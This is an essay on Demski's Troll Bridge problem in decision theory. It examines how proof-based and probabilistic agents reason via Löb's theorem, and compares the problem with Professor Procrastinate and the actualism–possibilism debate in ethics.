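He doesn't blame such an agent for staying off the bridge, since it acts only on what it can prove and it cannot prove that the bridge is safe. He objects to its certainty that crossing would end in disaster, because he thinks it should be uncertain what would happen. Others think the agent is right to be certain. If staying put is its only reasonable choice, one might also wonder why its beliefs about the bridge matter, so an agent that can take risks makes for a better test.

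### An agent that could take the risk

Demski's second version has an agent that uses probabilities and evidential supposition, with P and V as before. The agent follows these rules, in order:

- If P(cross) = 0, cross.
- If P(stay) = 0, stay.
- Otherwise, take the act with the higher V, and stay if they are equal.

The first two rules are the probabilistic chicken rule. The troll now blows up the bridge if and only if the first rule makes the agent cross. If the agent instead crosses because it expects crossing to be better, it gets 10.

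The proof also assumes that P assigns probability zero to anything PA refutes. The agent therefore instantly sees every logical consequence of what it knows. No real agent does this, but the assumption makes the proof easier to follow. B is again "if the agent crosses, U = −10".

1. Suppose that PA proves B.
2. Suppose also that the agent crosses.
3. It did not cross because of the second rule, which only ever makes it stay.
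4. It did not cross because of the third rule either. Since PA proves B, P gives no probability to crossing and getting anything other than −10, so V(cross) = −10. PA also proves that staying yields 0, so V(stay) = 0. The third rule would have made the agent stay.
5. So it crossed because of the first rule, and the troll blows up the bridge.
6. Therefore, if the agent crosses, U = −10. This is B.
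7. So if PA proves B, then B is true. PA can prove this too, and by Löb's theorem it proves B.

The agent is now certain of B. It calculates that V(cross) is −10 and V(stay) is 0, so it stays. If PA is sound, the first rule never applies, so the troll would have done nothing to an agent that crossed by comparing values.

In step 4, the agent lets a proof determine what it expects from an act. In *My Current Take on Counterfactuals*, Demski later proposed a way to cross the bridge that is meant to block the argument at this step.

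What makes this version damaging is how little the numbers matter. Suppose that the agent instead treated the troll as an ordinary hazard. It cannot be sure that it would cross for a good reason, since it can't prove that its logic is consistent, but it might think the chance of a bad reason fairly small. Call that chance p. Crossing would then be worth

10 × (1 − p) − 10 × p = 10 − 20p

on average, which is more than 0 whenever p is below one half. If the explosion costs L instead of 10, the agent should cross whenever p is below 10/(10 + L). The table compares this with the value that the agent actually arrives at.

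| Loss if the bridge blows up | Value of crossing if p = 0.01 | Cross if p is below | The agent's V(cross) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | −0.1 | 0.0099 | −1,000 |
| 10 | 9.8 | 0.5 | −10 |
| 0.000001 | 9.9 | 0.9999999 | −0.000001 |

In the first row, a cautious agent would also stay off the bridge, and reasonably so. In the last row, which uses Demski's figure, crossing risks a loss of a millionth of a unit for a possible gain of ten. An agent would have to be almost certain of the explosion to refuse, and this agent is certain. The proof used the size of the loss only in step 4, to show that crossing was worse than staying. It would work even with a loss of zero, because this agent stays when the two values are equal.

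I think this is the hardest fact for a defender of the agent to explain away as caution. Someone who declines a bet because it might go wrong should accept it at some smaller stake. Casper (2020), in *Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries*, makes the same point with a crossing worth 1, an explosion worth -0.0001, and a prior probability of 0.0001 that the bridge blows up. The expected value of attempting to cross is about 0.9999 by the ordinary calculation, yet the agent still refuses. Casper suggests that the agent should have kept its prior expectations about crossing, because the argument that changed them isn't useful to it.

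An evidentialist can point out that the agent has made no arithmetical mistake. The p in the formula is the probability of a bad reason before the agent supposes that it crosses. Evidential supposition uses the probability of a bad reason given that it crosses, which for this agent is 1. Putting 1 into the formula gives −10, as the agent says. A skilled chess player who knows that skilled players never sacrifice is in the same position, except that she could notice that her certainty came from one of two possible conventions, while the agent's comes from a theorem.

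Demski answers that the theorem holds only because the agent is disposed to accept it as a reason not to cross. Nothing about the bridge or the troll makes crossing foolish. He thinks the proof-based agent at least has an independent reason for caution, since it never takes chances and can never prove that the bridge is safe. The probabilistic agent could cross as a calculated risk, so he considers its reasoning entirely circular.

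### The resemblance to the Smoking Lesion

Demski has come to think of Troll Bridge as "the real smoking lesion". The two problems match point by point.

| | Smoking Lesion | Troll Bridge |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden fault | A lesion | Inconsistent logic |
| Act that the fault encourages | Smoking | Crossing |
| Harm that the fault does | Cancer | The troll blows up the bridge |
| Why the agent refrains | Smokers are more likely to have the lesion | A proof that crossing leads to an explosion |

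The proof-based agent evaluates crossing by adding "I cross" to what it knows and seeing what it can deduce, which is how one treats an observation. It is not officially an evidentialist, because it has no probabilities and never conditions on anything. But Demski takes treating actions like observations to be the central idea of EDT, so he expects the two kinds of agent to fail in the same situations.

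I think the differences between the two problems are at least as interesting. In the Smoking Lesion, the correlation is a fact about other people, which the agent could in principle check. At the bridge, the agent works out from its own code that crossing goes with inconsistency, partly by reasoning about what would follow if it proved this. The connection is also stronger at the bridge. With the earlier stakes, an agent facing the lesion would smoke if the correlation were weak enough or the enjoyment great enough. Raising the reward for crossing, even to a million, would not change the bridge agent's decision, because every step of the proof would still hold.

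### Changing the agent's code

A commenter on the post noticed that the argument seems to depend on details of the agent. If the proof-based agent finds no useful proof, its last line makes it stay. He argued that if this default were "cross" instead, crossing would no longer show that PA has proved anything, and the argument would fail.

Demski replied first that it would be worrying enough if an agent's good sense depended on its default action, since nobody knows how to pick the right default in advance. His second reply was to change the troll. The troll is meant to punish crossing for a dumb reason, and crossing because a search came up empty is arguably a dumb reason. The new troll therefore blows up the bridge if PA is inconsistent or if the agent reaches its last line. Demski thought the proof would then work again, though he said he hadn't checked it in detail. The change also weakens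 his complaint, since one can no longer accuse the agent of acting as though it controlled the consistency of PA, only of thinking badly of an act because of a circular argument about its own sanity.

He makes the same adjustment for the probabilistic agent: the troll also blows up the bridge if the agent crosses when the two values are equal. This seems unnecessary as long as the explosion has any negative value, because under the supposition that PA proves B, crossing is worth less than staying and there is no tie.

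The commenter then proposed a more general agent that searches through possible expected values, and claimed that it avoided the problem. Demski went through the cases and found that it didn't, and the commenter agreed.

The agent might instead learn from experience. According to the proof, the bridge would blow up, but if the agent crossed a few times at random, it would presumably see that the bridge is fine. Designers of learning systems often add random exploration for this reason, so that the system tries every option now and then, even one that looks poor. Suppose the agent faces the bridge repeatedly. With a small probability, it explores by tossing a coin to decide whether to cross. Otherwise it follows the same rules as before, with ties broken at random.

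But an exploring agent crosses because of a coin toss, not because crossing is a good idea. The troll in this version therefore blows up the bridge if the agent is exploring or if PA is inconsistent. Suppose PA proves that crossing yields −10 on some round, and the agent crosses on that round anyway. The agent knew that staying was better, so either it was exploring or PA is inconsistent, and the troll blows up the bridge in both cases. So if PA proves that crossing yields −10, then crossing does yield −10, and Löb's theorem completes the proof as before.

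Suppose the agent explores on 2% of rounds, and a coin toss sends it over the bridge on half of those, or 1% of all rounds. Having found the proof, it never crosses otherwise. It then averages −0.1 per round, and every crossing in its records ends in an explosion, so the exploration that was supposed to correct its mistake supplies evidence for it instead. If it also crossed on the other 98% of rounds, it would average 0.98 × 10 − 0.01 × 10 = 9.7 per round, and its recorded crossings would average about 9.8. Each history is consistent with the policy that produced it, much as with the two populations of chess players.

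Demski argues that exploration and the chicken rule are closely related. Two small changes turn the chicken rule into exploration. The first is to have the agent take any act whose probability is below some small number ε, instead of only those with probability zero. The second is to have it take each act at random with probability ε. The chicken rule ensures that the agent can reason about an act without contradiction, while exploration gives it some experience of the act. In either case, the agent sometimes takes an act only because it otherwise wouldn't, and a troll can punish that.

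The chicken rule protects an agent from spurious proofs, which are much more common than trolls, but it makes the agent fail at Troll Bridge. Casper describes the same choice by asking what an agent should do if someone shows it a proof that it will take a certain action. An agent that goes along with such proofs can be led into taking the five-dollar bill, and one that is prepared to defy them can be kept off the bridge. Demski does not recommend dropping the rule. He thinks that either designers would need an altogether different way to reject spurious proofs, or Troll Bridge may be too hard and they have to accept that agents will fail it.

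### Why an ordinary learner is not an example

A typical reinforcement learner estimates the reward for each action and updates that estimate with experience. It explores, but it doesn't prove theorems about itself. It can still go wrong if a troll blows up the bridge whenever it crosses to explore. If its initial estimate for crossing is low, it will cross only when exploring, see an explosion each time, and never learn that crossing is safe when it isn't exploring.

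Demski does not count this as a case of Troll Bridge, because the outcome depends on the learner's initial estimate of the value of crossing. If that estimate is high enough, the learner crosses without exploring, gets 10, and keeps crossing. The agents that reason by logic become certain that crossing leads to disaster, whatever they believed beforehand.

One could try to make the learner's failure inevitable too, by having the troll blow up the bridge unless the learner has a record of successful crossings to justify another one. No learner could then succeed, because its first success would require an earlier one. But Demski finds nothing wrong with the learner's response. This troll makes the bridge dangerous for every learner, so it is right to stop crossing, just as it is right to stop putting your hand in a fire if you get burned every time.

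The same test helps with the exploring agent of the previous example. Its records look just like the unlucky learner's, so the records can't be the problem. Unlike the learner, it would have stopped crossing as soon as it found the proof, even after a long history of success.

### Agents that do not see every consequence

All the probabilistic proofs so far assume an agent that knows every logical consequence of its beliefs. Real reasoners know only the consequences they have worked out, and several of Demski's commenters thought that such a reasoner could cross the bridge. If it were fairly confident in its logic, but not certain, it could estimate a 99% chance that crossing yields 10, and cross. Demski replied that if this agent finds the argument for B and accepts it, its confidence in B goes to 100% and the estimate no longer matters. The argument applies to any agent that accepts the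 proofs it finds and eventually finds this one.

One commenter argued that the proof fails on either reading of "PA proves B" in step 1. If it means that a proof exists, step 4 fails, because a limited agent might not have found the proof and might cross because its estimate is favourable. If it means that the agent's own search would find a proof, step 4 holds, but a limited search can establish only finitely many things, so it doesn't contain all of PA and Löb's theorem does not apply to it.

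Demski accepted that the phrase must have the second meaning. He thought that a limited theorem prover could still go through Löb's argument about itself, with extra assumptions, and he referred the commenter to a version of the theorem for proofs of limited length. Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, measures a proof by its length in characters. Let p(k) be a claim about a program with a setting k, such as the length of its proof search. Suppose one can prove, for every k, that if p(k) has a proof of at most f(k) characters, then p(k) is true. If f also grows fast enough as k increases, then one can prove p(k) for every k above some threshold. For a well-designed theorem prover, it is enough that f outgrows the logarithm of k.

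The dilemma omits this possibility. The proof search is finite, but the theorem applies to the reasoning about the search, which takes place in a system as strong as PA.

In Critch's main example, two copies of a program play a game in which each can cooperate or defect. Each copy searches for a proof, up to k characters long, that the other will cooperate. It cooperates if it finds one and defects if it doesn't. If k is large enough, both copies cooperate. This is surprising, because it looks as though each copy must wait for the other until both give up and defect. Critch asked dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists what would happen, and none gave the right answer with a valid argument. The copies cooperate because a proof that they cooperate would make them do so, and by the bounded theorem that is enough for such a proof to exist. So the kind of argument that keeps an agent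 off the bridge can also bring about an outcome that both players want.

The theorem does not cover searches below the threshold, and Demski admitted that there is no general guarantee that a limited search will find the right proof. *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals* includes a version of Eisenstat's original example in which the agent looks only at proofs up to length n. The length of the proof that action 1 would yield 0 then grows only with the logarithm of n, so the agent can find it if n is large enough. Making n a thousand times larger adds little more than a fixed amount to the proof's length. PA can also prove that action 1 would yield 10, using a proof that traces the agent's computation and shows that it takes action 2. But that proof has to be longer than n, because the agent would have taken action 1 if it had found the proof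 in time.

The problem also arises outside arithmetic. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) lists the conditions on an agent's beliefs that produce Löb's theorem once the agent can form sentences that refer to themselves. The agent must believe whatever its logic proves. If it believes p and that p implies q, it must believe q. If it believes something, it must believe that it believes it. Many standard models of rational belief include all of these conditions. A limited reasoner can escape the theorem by violating one of them, but being unsure of some things does not violate any.

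Logical induction is the most elaborate attempt to model a reasoner of this kind. It assigns probabilities to mathematical claims before they are proved or refuted, and revises them as proofs come in. The probabilities behave like prices in a market where traders bet on which claims will turn out to be true, and no efficiently computable trading strategy can make unlimited profits at limited risk. An agent that chooses by these probabilities, and explores occasionally, can face a long series of troll bridges. *Musings on Exploration* describes the version in which the troll blows up the bridge exactly when the agent is exploring. Staying is worth 0.5, a safe crossing 1 and an explosion 0. These are the original problem's payoffs rescaled, so crossing is again worth the risk if the chance of an explosion is below one half.

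Demski claims that such an agent may cross for a long time, collecting its reward each time and apparently learning that the bridge is safe, before it finds the Löbian proof and stops. If he is right, neither uncertainty about logic nor a long record of success is enough to protect an agent.

This result is also the least secure, since Demski leaves the proof out of his post because it is more complicated. *passing troll bridge* calls the argument for these agents "rather sketchy" and reports that further discussion had suggested the bridge might be passable. The doubt is about how the market behaves when a proof may soon appear. For the agent that sees every consequence at once, PA's proof of B immediately fixes the value of crossing. For a logical inductor, one has to show that prices would move far enough and early enough to make the agent stay, and whether they do may depend on the details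 of the market.

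## The case that the inference is sound

Some readers of *Troll Bridge* thought that the agent was right to stay off the bridge, and for the right reason. One commenter restated its reasoning plainly to show how sane it sounds. If the agent crosses, it must have proved that crossing is a good idea. It has then proved its own consistency, which only an inconsistent system can do, so the bridge blows up and the agent should not cross. This is Eisenstat's original argument applied to the bridge.

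This version is hard to call circular, because no step assumes that crossing is bad. It relies on Gödel's theorem, which doesn't depend on anything about the bridge. Demski had objected that a chess player must work out what a move leads to before she can call it insane. The commenter answered that Troll Bridge is a rare case in which an agent can prove that an action would be insane without first working out its consequences. Demski later said he could see himself deciding that the proof-based agent is more like a sensible player than a crazy one.

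The agent also gets the best available guarantee, because staying put can't yield less than 0.

### An act that reveals a flaw

Demski also complained that the agent reasons as though it could control whether PA is consistent. The commenter replied with the example of a man who jumps off a roof if and only if he can (falsely) prove that jumping is wise. Jumping would show that he was already insane, but he doesn't control his sanity by choosing whether to jump. In the same way, crossing would only show that PA was already inconsistent.

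Demski replied that he never meant that the agent has any opinion about control. It chooses an act by what the act implies, so it behaves just as it would if it had control. Defenders of CDT make the same complaint about the smoker who abstains to avoid bad news about a lesion, that he acts as if he controlled whether he has it. The roof example also makes the defence look better than it is. A fall would injure the man whether or not he was sane, so he has a reason to stay put that has nothing to do with his sanity. The agent has no such separate reason to avoid crossing, because the bridge would have held.

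Another commenter went further and argued that the agent really can control the consistency of PA, as can anything else. If someone who reasons in PA saw a rolling ball stop and also saw it keep rolling, that would make PA inconsistent. The only reason to say that nobody could see this is that it is contradictory, and an agent that can't prove PA consistent isn't entitled to rely on that reason. Likewise, if the agent's code implies that it won't do something and it does it anyway, it has made PA inconsistent. The commenter held that anyone who objects to this conclusion should give the agent a new theory of logic.

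Demski thought this confused two levels. An agent that uses PA can't prove that PA is consistent, but it can prove that a ball doesn't both stop and keep rolling. So it is sure about the world and unsure only about PA. He didn't directly object to the idea that one could make PA inconsistent by doing what PA proves one won't do. But he found it absurd that the agent believes this, in some sense, just because it believes it.

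The commenter then gave perhaps the best short statement of the defence. Anyone who reads the code can see that if this agent crosses, PA is inconsistent, so the agent is right about the kind of agent it is. The outcome looks bad, but that doesn't prove the agent made a mistake. An agent built to act only once it was sure its logic was consistent would never act. It wouldn't be making a mistake either, because the certainty it was looking for doesn't exist.

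One reader also defended the inference by arguing that supposing a statement that a theory neither proves nor refutes should mean adding it to the theory as an axiom. Set theorists do this with the axiom of choice, which the other standard axioms leave open. PA likewise leaves open whether the agent crosses, and adding "the agent crosses" to PA lets one prove that PA is inconsistent and the bridge blows up. On this view, the agent has only deduced what follows from its supposition.

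The expanded theory is consistent if PA is, so the agent's belief is at least coherent. But in the mathematical structures that satisfy the theory, the "proof" that makes the agent cross has a length greater than any ordinary whole number. A real agent that crossed would have found a finite proof first, so it is unclear why these structures should be a guide to what would happen at a real bridge.

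Defenders can also ask what a critic would put in place of the agent's reasoning, since an agent that may never reason from its crossing back to the proof behind it may lose good inferences along with bad ones. Suppose a bridge is safe if and only if someone can prove that it is safe. An agent might reason that if it crosses, it must have proved the bridge safe, so the bridge is safe and it should cross. A critic replied that the agent doesn't need to reason about its own crossing. Because of how the bridge works, "if PA proves that the bridge is safe, it is safe" is true, and Löb's theorem then gives a proof of safety that never mentions the agent.

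The next suggestion, a bridge that is safe if and only if the agent would decide to cross, didn't settle the matter either. An agent that knows the bridge is unsafe and knows it won't cross also knows that the "if and only if" holds, since both halves are false, but it should still stay away.

### Whether the troll plays fair

A problem that punishes agents for how they think can make any decision theory look bad, so defenders may reasonably ask what the troll is punishing. One commenter proposed that a "dumb reason" might mean crossing despite a proof that crossing yields −10. Under that definition, every agent that chooses by comparing expected values will fail, whichever kind of supposition it uses, provided it expects more than −10 from staying.

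The argument is a variant of the usual one. Suppose PA proves "if the agent crosses, U = −10", and the agent crosses. Either the chicken rule made it cross, or it expected more than −10 from crossing despite the proof. The troll punishes crossing in both cases. So if PA proves the sentence, the sentence is true, and by Löb's theorem PA does prove it. A CDT agent then does no better than an EDT agent, and the bridge problem doesn't show which of them reasons better.

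Demski replied that this troll begs the question. It punishes anyone whose expectations depart from what they can prove, even though the dispute is about whether expectations should follow proofs in this way. The only surprise is that it also punishes EDT agents, whose expectations do follow proofs. He thinks a fair troll must use a notion of bad reasoning that supporters of the theory being tested would accept.

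Demski reports that some supporters of the proof-based theory think it makes perfect sense for the agent to believe that its act controls the consistency of PA, which would make the problem unfair. He agrees that whether Troll Bridge counts against the theory depends almost entirely on whether that belief is unreasonable.

The complaint is weaker for the probabilistic agent. The troll punishes this agent only if it crosses because it gave crossing a probability of zero. The rule of taking an action for that reason exists to keep the agent's probabilities well defined, and few evidentialists would call it a good reason to cross.

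The rarity of trolls is also no defence. Demski does not claim that they are common, and the practical case he mentions involves alien superintelligences trolling an artificial one. He uses outlandish cases because it is hard to tell what a theory of supposition implies in complicated real ones.

### An agent that doesn't wait for proof

The plain-English argument depends on its first step, that any agent that crosses must have proved crossing is good. This is true of the proof-based agent, because its designer told it to act only on proof, but not of the probabilistic agent, which can cross because the odds look good. Andrew Jacob Sauer pointed out in a comment on the post that this reason "doesn't betray an inconsistency". If the agent survived, it would also have a third party's confirmation that its logic was sound.

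Without that step, Gödel's theorem doesn't show that crossing leads to disaster. The proof for the probabilistic agent has to first suppose that PA proves crossing disastrous, then show that only a malfunctioning agent would cross anyway. So crossing is a sign of bad reasoning only because of the belief that crossing is bad.

This is why Demski concedes the point only for the proof-based agent. The probabilistic agent's reasoning still seems "completely wrong" to him. He thinks that even an agent that considers itself more likely to cross for a dumb reason than a good one shouldn't be certain that its reason would be dumb.

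A defender can still say that the probabilistic agent is right about what kind of agent it is. But it is that kind of agent only because it accepts the proof, whereas the proof-based agent's policy was in place before anyone asked about the bridge.

### A player whose skill varies

The best case for the disputed inference outside Troll Bridge concerns agents whose later choices vary in quality. The commenter who had defended the bridge agent imagined a chess player who is sharper on some days than on others. If her last few moves were dumb, she shouldn't rely on her skill today. The commenter saw no reason why she shouldn't work this out in advance, and be careful with moves that look especially good to a bad player but turn out especially badly when a bad player makes them.

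Some invented numbers show that this can be sensible. Suppose one day in ten is a bad day. In a certain position, a flashy attack appeals to her on 80% of bad days and 20% of good ones. The attack wins 80% of the time on good days and 20% on bad days, and a quiet move wins 65% of the time on either. Before she has any feeling about the attack, its chance of winning is

0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74

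which is better than the quiet move. But then she notices that the attack appeals to her. The probability that she is having a bad day rises to

(0.1 × 0.8) / (0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.2) = 0.08/0.26, or about 0.31

and the attack's chance of winning falls to about 0.62. She should make the quiet move. A CDT player would agree, because the appeal is something she has already noticed, and she doesn't have to suppose any act in order to learn from it.

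In the commenter's own, more ambitious example, three subroutines vote on each of a chess player's moves, and she doesn't know how much weight each one carries. Timmy votes for moving big pieces, Johnny for good chess, and Spike for winning, taking into account that the other two also vote. Each can give a move anything from none to all of its weight.

The player can choose move A, B or C. A and B lead to a gambit that Timmy would ruin if he could outvote the others later. Johnny calculates that if he were playing alone, A and B would win 80% of the time and C 75%, so he gives A and B a full vote each and C nothing. Timmy gives A nothing, B a fifth of a vote and C a full vote.

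On the board, A and B are equally good, but Spike wants to vote for A and against B because B can beat A only with Timmy's help. If B wins, Timmy is probably strong and will ruin the gambit. Spike must also decide how strongly to vote for C, the safe move. The table gives the totals for three invented sets of weights. In each, Spike votes 100% for A, 0% for B, and either 0% or 80% for C.

| Weights of Timmy, Johnny and Spike | A | B | C without Spike's vote | C with 80% of it | Could Timmy ruin the gambit? |
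|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20, 0.50, 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.54 | 0.20 | 0.44 | No |
| 0.45, 0.35, 0.20 | 0.55 | 0.44 | 0.45 | 0.61 | No |
| 0.52, 0.43, 0.05 | 0.48 | 0.534 | 0.52 | 0.56 | Yes |

If Spike gives C nothing, B wins in the last row and Timmy ruins the gambit. If Spike gives C 80% of his vote, C wins in the last row, but also in the middle row, where the gambit would have worked. The commenter compared this to choosing between a test's false positives and false negatives.

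The commenter thought that Spike has to make the kind of inference Demski disliked, from the hypothetical choice of B to bad play afterwards. The inference is clearly reasonable here, and Demski conceded the general point about varying skill. But a defender of CDT can explain Spike's vote too. The weights are a background state that the vote doesn't change. Spike can go through the possible weights, work out which move each way of voting would produce and how the game would then go, and average the results. He can therefore vote against B without treating his own vote as evidence, even though B's victory is bad news about Timmy.

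Timmy's tastes also give the example a source of information outside the verdict. He likes B a little and A not at all, and he would have these tastes even if Spike had never thought about what B's victory would reveal.

### Professor Procrastinate

Philosophers have long discussed a human version of the problem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Actualism and Possibilism in Ethics* (2019) describes a graduate student who asks Professor Procrastinate to review a paper before a job talk. If the professor agrees and writes the review, the student will get a first-rate job offer. If she declines, the student will ask someone else, get mediocre comments and receive a second-rate offer. If she agrees and doesn't write it, the student will get no offer. She can write the review, but if she agreed to, she wouldn't. The question is whether she should agree.

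Holly Smith published the original version in 1978. In *Oughts, options, and actualism* (1986), Jackson and Pargetter used a variant to argue that the agent should decline.

Let the first-rate offer be worth 10, the second-rate offer 6 and no offer 0. If q is the probability that she writes the review after agreeing to, then agreeing is worth

10 × q + 0 × (1 − q) = 10q

and she should agree only if q is above 0.6. Suppose that she has agreed to twenty reviews in the past and written three. If she takes q to be 3/20, agreeing is worth 1.5 and declining is worth 6. Her refusal has the form of the disputed inference, since she turns down the first step of the best plan because she expects to act badly afterwards. Yet it looks like ordinary good sense. Unless agreeing is itself a sign of how diligent she is, evidential and causal supposition also give the same answer.

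Philosophers usually simplify the case by assuming a definite fact about what Procrastinate would do, so that q is 0. They disagree about whether this fact matters, though they can agree completely about what she is able to do. Actualists judge an act by what the agent would in fact do next, so they say that Procrastinate ought to decline. Possibilists judge it by the best that the agent could do next, so they say that she ought to agree, since that is part of the best series of acts open to her.

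The PhilPapers entry *Actualism and Possibilism in Ethics* lists three features that all such cases share. The agent can do the act well, do it badly or not do it. Doing it well is best, not doing it is second best and doing it badly is worst. If she did it, she would do it badly. The chess player who declined the queen sacrifice believed she was in such a case, but the third feature was missing, because a skilled player would not have played the sacrifice badly.

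An obvious objection to possibilism is that someone who follows it may take the first step of the best plan and end up with the worst result. The objection is stronger when the stakes are higher, because a possibilist must still say that Procrastinate ought to agree even if a missing review would lead to a tragedy. A friend who knows her habits should surely advise her to decline. The philosopher Fred Feldman, a possibilist, accepts this but denies that good advice has to be true. If hundreds of lives depend on a child turning right, and the child always does the opposite of what adults say, nobody should tell him to turn right, even though he ought to.

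Possibilists also distinguish unconditional from conditional obligations. Procrastinate ought unconditionally to agree and write the review, but given that she won't write it, she ought to decline. Possibilists can therefore come close to actualists on what to do in practice while still insisting that she has failed in her duty.

The question also arises for prudence. The philosopher Christopher Woodard describes a nervous flyer who would do best to buy a plane ticket and board the plane, but who would stay at home after buying the ticket. He finds it hard to believe that this is irrelevant to whether she should buy it. He argues that if it matters for prudence, it should matter for morality too. His example is the closest of these to decision theory, because it involves a wasted fare rather than anyone's rights or blame.

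### The charge that actualists excuse vice

Possibilists object that actualism lets people escape their obligations by having bad characters. A diligent professor would have to review the paper, while Procrastinate gets out of it because she is lazy.

Worse, actualism can recommend a wrong that the agent could easily avoid. Suppose a murderer will kill ten people tomorrow if he kills nobody today, but will kill nobody tomorrow if he kills one person today. He could kill nobody on either day. An actualist compares one death with ten and must say that he ought to kill today.

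Possibilism has a milder version of the same problem. The Stanford Encyclopedia entry describes Apathetic Andy, who could play video games tonight and still give money to charity tomorrow, but will give only if he spends tonight reading the philosopher Peter Singer, whose work he finds tedious. Because playing games is part of one of the best plans open to him, a possibilist has to permit it, even though Andy will then keep his money and his character won't improve.

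The charge about vice has less force against a person who is asking which choice would turn out best. She may decline the review without thinking that her laziness excuses her. But self-fulfilling pessimism raises a similar worry, since someone can use a forecast of failure as an excuse never to try.

Several views lie between the two. Jackson and Pargetter say that what Procrastinate ought to do depends on which options one compares. She ought to decline if the choice is between agreeing and declining, but she ought to agree and write the review if the choice is among the longer courses of action. *The Stakes of the Actualism-Possibilism Dispute* (2009) quotes them distinguishing how to evaluate an option from how to select the right set of options.

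She can't follow both recommendations, which looks like a reason to reject Jackson and Pargetter's view. *Chancy Decisions and Actualist Obligations* (2009) reproduces their reply that she ought to decline only because she wouldn't write the review if she agreed. If she agreed and then wrote it, that reason would no longer hold, and she would have done everything she ought. However, Jackson and Pargetter must give up a natural principle of reasoning about duty. On their view she ought to agree and write the review, but it doesn't follow that she ought to agree.

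In *Actualism Has Control Issues*, Cohen and Timmerman (2016) argue that actualists draw a morally irrelevant distinction among facts about what an agent would do, even though she has the same kind of control over all of them. They propose a revised view that takes this control into account. They also show that the forecast about Procrastinate is partly up to her.

Securitists make control the central question. Cohen and Timmerman explain in *Probabilism* that a course of action is securable for an agent if she can now form an intention such that, if she formed it, she would carry out the course. Suppose that Procrastinate would agree only insincerely, but that if she sincerely decided now to agree and write the review, she would write it. A simple actualist tells her to decline, because as things stand agreeing would lead to no review. A securitist tells her to make the sincere decision.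 If no decision she could make now would get the review written, the securitist also tells her to decline.

This test separates Procrastinate from the chess player rather well. A skilled player who decided to sacrifice her queen and play for mate would win 95% of the time. Her forecast of failure holds only for people who sacrifice without her skill, so she can make the better plan work. She isn't certain of her skill, but with a 90% chance of being on form, her overall chance of success is 86.5%.

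Critics object that securitists still excuse the truly vicious, since someone with a bad enough character may be unable to secure anything decent. Timmerman and Cohen (2016), in *Moral Obligations*, distinguish two moral "oughts", which they claim keeps the advantages of actualism and possibilism without their apparent problems. Michael McKinsey had already proposed ranking obligations in 1979. On his view, Procrastinate has a primary obligation to agree and write the review, and a secondary one to decline if she won't do that.

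### Planning around oneself or sticking to the plan

Economists and decision theorists ask a similar question about rational choice over time. Suppose Procrastinate cares about the student today but will prefer to do almost anything else when the evening for writing comes. She might approach the decision in one of three ways.

- A naive chooser picks the best plan and ignores the fact that she will abandon it. She agrees, doesn't write the review, and gets 0.
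- A sophisticated chooser predicts what she will prefer later and treats it as a limit on what she can achieve. She sees that agreeing would lead to 0, so she declines and gets 6.
- A resolute chooser adopts the best plan and then carries it out because it was her plan, even though she would otherwise prefer to stop. She agrees, writes the review, and gets 10.

The economist Peter Hammond did much to develop the analysis of sophisticated choice. The philosopher Edward McClennen defended resolute choice in *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* (1990).

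The sophisticated chooser works backwards from the last decision, much as an actualist looks at what would actually happen next. She may also give up some value to bind herself. If she gives up c to guarantee that she writes the review, she gets 10 − c, which is better than declining as long as c is below 4. McClennen argues that the resolute chooser gets the full 10 without giving anything up. By the standards both choosers share at the start, the resolute chooser does better.

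A defender of sophisticated choice can ask where this resolve comes from. When the evening comes, writing the review is still the option she likes least, despite the plan she made last week. If she can write it anyway because she planned to, then it was never true that she would fail to write it. The two approaches disagree mainly about whether a rational person can make a reliable forecast false by resolving to act differently, and less about what to do with such a forecast.

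In practice, people don't always carry out their resolutions. Suppose Procrastinate writes a review with probability r when she seriously resolves to write it. Agreeing is then worth 10r, and she should still decline unless r is above 0.6. She needs to know how often her serious resolutions have succeeded, and she may not be able to learn this from her record of three reviews out of twenty, since it may include many that she agreed to without much thought. Resolute choice gives her another option to evaluate, but she still has to forecast how it will turn out.

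### Where the forecast comes from

Procrastinate's reasoning is good because her forecast does not depend on the verdict it supports. Even if she were told that she ought to agree, she would still have written only three reviews out of twenty. She was unreliable before the student asked, and would have been just as unreliable if she had never considered refusing.

The forecast does not survive in this way in the circular chess case. If skilled players start making the sacrifice, a player who sacrifices is no longer likely to be unskilled, and the reason to avoid the sacrifice disappears. For this reason, Demski's restated principle allows an earlier judgement that a move is dumb, but not a judgement that depends on the bad play it predicts. The probabilistic agent at the bridge has no earlier judgement of this kind and no record of crossing for dumb reasons.

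A sound forecast can become outdated. If Procrastinate turns down every request for ten years, her record will still be three out of twenty, and all of that evidence will be at least ten years old. She may have become more reliable without having had any chance to find out. That gives her a reason to test herself on a review where failure would do little harm, but it doesn't make her original refusal circular.

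Suppose a colleague has written nineteen of the twenty reviews she agreed to. By the same formula, agreeing is worth 9.5 to her and declining 6. But she has heard that sensible professors always decline requests like this one, because agreeing would be a sign of poor judgement, and professors with poor judgement never finish their reviews. She concludes that if she agreed, she wouldn't finish this one, so she declines. Her conclusion might be reasonable if sensible professors had some separate reason for refusing. If they refuse only because each of them has gone through the same argument, she has ignored her nineteen finished reviews in favour of a forecast that would no longer be justified once they all began to agree.

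## The causal answer: right for an observer, wrong for the one who decides

The professor who finishes nineteen reviews out of twenty mistakenly treats her own agreement as if someone had told her about it. A colleague who believed that sensible professors always refuse would have some reason to doubt her judgement if he heard that she had agreed. But she is still deciding, and agreeing would not make her judgement any worse.

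One of Demski's readers drew the same distinction in the bridge problem. Anyone who knows the agent's code and sees the agent start to cross should infer that its reasoning is inconsistent and expect an explosion. While deciding, the agent itself should consider only what crossing would cause, not what else it would imply. Demski replied that this was the problem he had been pointing out.

The same reader also held, and Demski agreed, that inconsistent logic would make the agent cross but crossing would not make its logic inconsistent. An observer can infer a cause from its effect, as a doctor infers measles from a rash, but creating a rash would not cause measles.

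### Crossing the bridge under causal supposition

Suppose the agent thinks there is a 1% chance that its logic is broken, so that any crossing would be for a bad reason. This is a background state, because crossing does not cause it. Causal supposition therefore keeps its probability at 0.01 whichever act the agent is considering:

U(cross) = 0.99 × 10 + 0.01 × (−10) = 9.8
U(stay) = 0

The agent crosses. The figure of 9.8 comes from treating the troll as an ordinary hazard, and CDT explains why the agent may keep treating it that way while supposing that it crosses.

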